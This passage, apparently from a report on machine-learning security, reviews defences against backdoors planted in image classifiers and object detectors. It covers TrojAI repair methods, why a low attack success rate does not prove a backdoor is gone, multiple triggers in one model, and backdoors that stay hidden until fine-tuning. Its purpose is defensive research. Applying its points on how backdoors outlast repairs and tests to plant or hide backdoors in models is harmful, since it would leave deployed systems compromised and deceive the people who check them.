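Pruning harmed clean models more than backdoored ones, so a company that pruned every model as a precaution would damage some clean ones.

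Correcting the activations worked much better, but SRI used models and triggered images that most defenders don't have. The team trained the extra network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with planted patch triggers, and used up to 20 triggered images from each model. A very different trigger might get past the correction. In a separate test, reference images from another domain raised the ASR after correction from 17.8% to 29.0%. Like ODPure, this method acts on each image as it arrives and leaves the backdoored weights in place.

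Other TrojAI teams did change the weights. One method, SEAM, retrains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both its ordinary task and the backdoor, then restores the ordinary task by training on a few correctly labelled images. Confusion training, described earlier, also uses random labels, but relies on the backdoor surviving them. The backdoor can survive there and not in SEAM because only confusion training keeps training the model on the poisoned images. Another method, ETF-FT, replaces the final layer with a fixed, symmetrical set of weights and fine-tunes everything before it. Reese and colleagues say SEAM outperformed earlier defences, but their summary gives no figures for how much of a backdoor either method leaves behind.

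Overall, they judge that removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance is "an unsolved scientific problem". Repairs can reduce the threat, but defenders can't be certain that the model is clean.

### Why a low ASR is not proof of removal

Researchers usually test a repaired model with the trigger they planted. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure its attack success rate. Trigger inversion may produce a substitute to test with, but a repair that stops the substitute may not stop the original.

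Even with the right trigger, ASR measures only how often the target class wins. In the earlier softmax example, a photograph of a man scores 8 for "person" and 1 for "teddy bear", and the bull's-eye adds 12 to the "teddy bear" score. Suppose a repair halves that addition to 6. "Teddy bear" now scores 7 and loses, so the ASR on photographs like this one is 0%, even though the model still has half its original response to the trigger. If a bag hides part of the man and the "person" score falls to 6, "teddy bear" wins again, with a probability of 73%. A larger or clearer bull's-eye could have the same effect; Chen and colleagues' noise trigger worked far more often when they made it stronger.

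A model can also contain more than one backdoor, and testing one trigger gives no information about the others. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in a single small classifier. Each had an ASR of 100%, and clean accuracy stayed close to normal.

A detector with a low attack success rate (ASR) may still fail on the trigger. If a repair stops the "teddy bear" box but doesn't restore the "person" box, the ASR falls to zero but the car still doesn't detect the person. Testers therefore also need to measure the true detection rate, which should be high after a repair.

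Later training can change a model's attack success rate (ASR). The backdoor in *Poison-then-Hide* is inactive until the victim fine-tunes the model, so a test before then would show a low ASR even though the backdoor is intact.

Reese and colleagues suggest combining a filter on incoming images that needs little compute with slower, offline correction of the model using the images the filter rejects. Those images could show the defender what the trigger looks like, which neither fine-tuning nor pruning reveals. A developer who still has the training set can do better by finding and removing the poisoned images, then training a new model from random weights.
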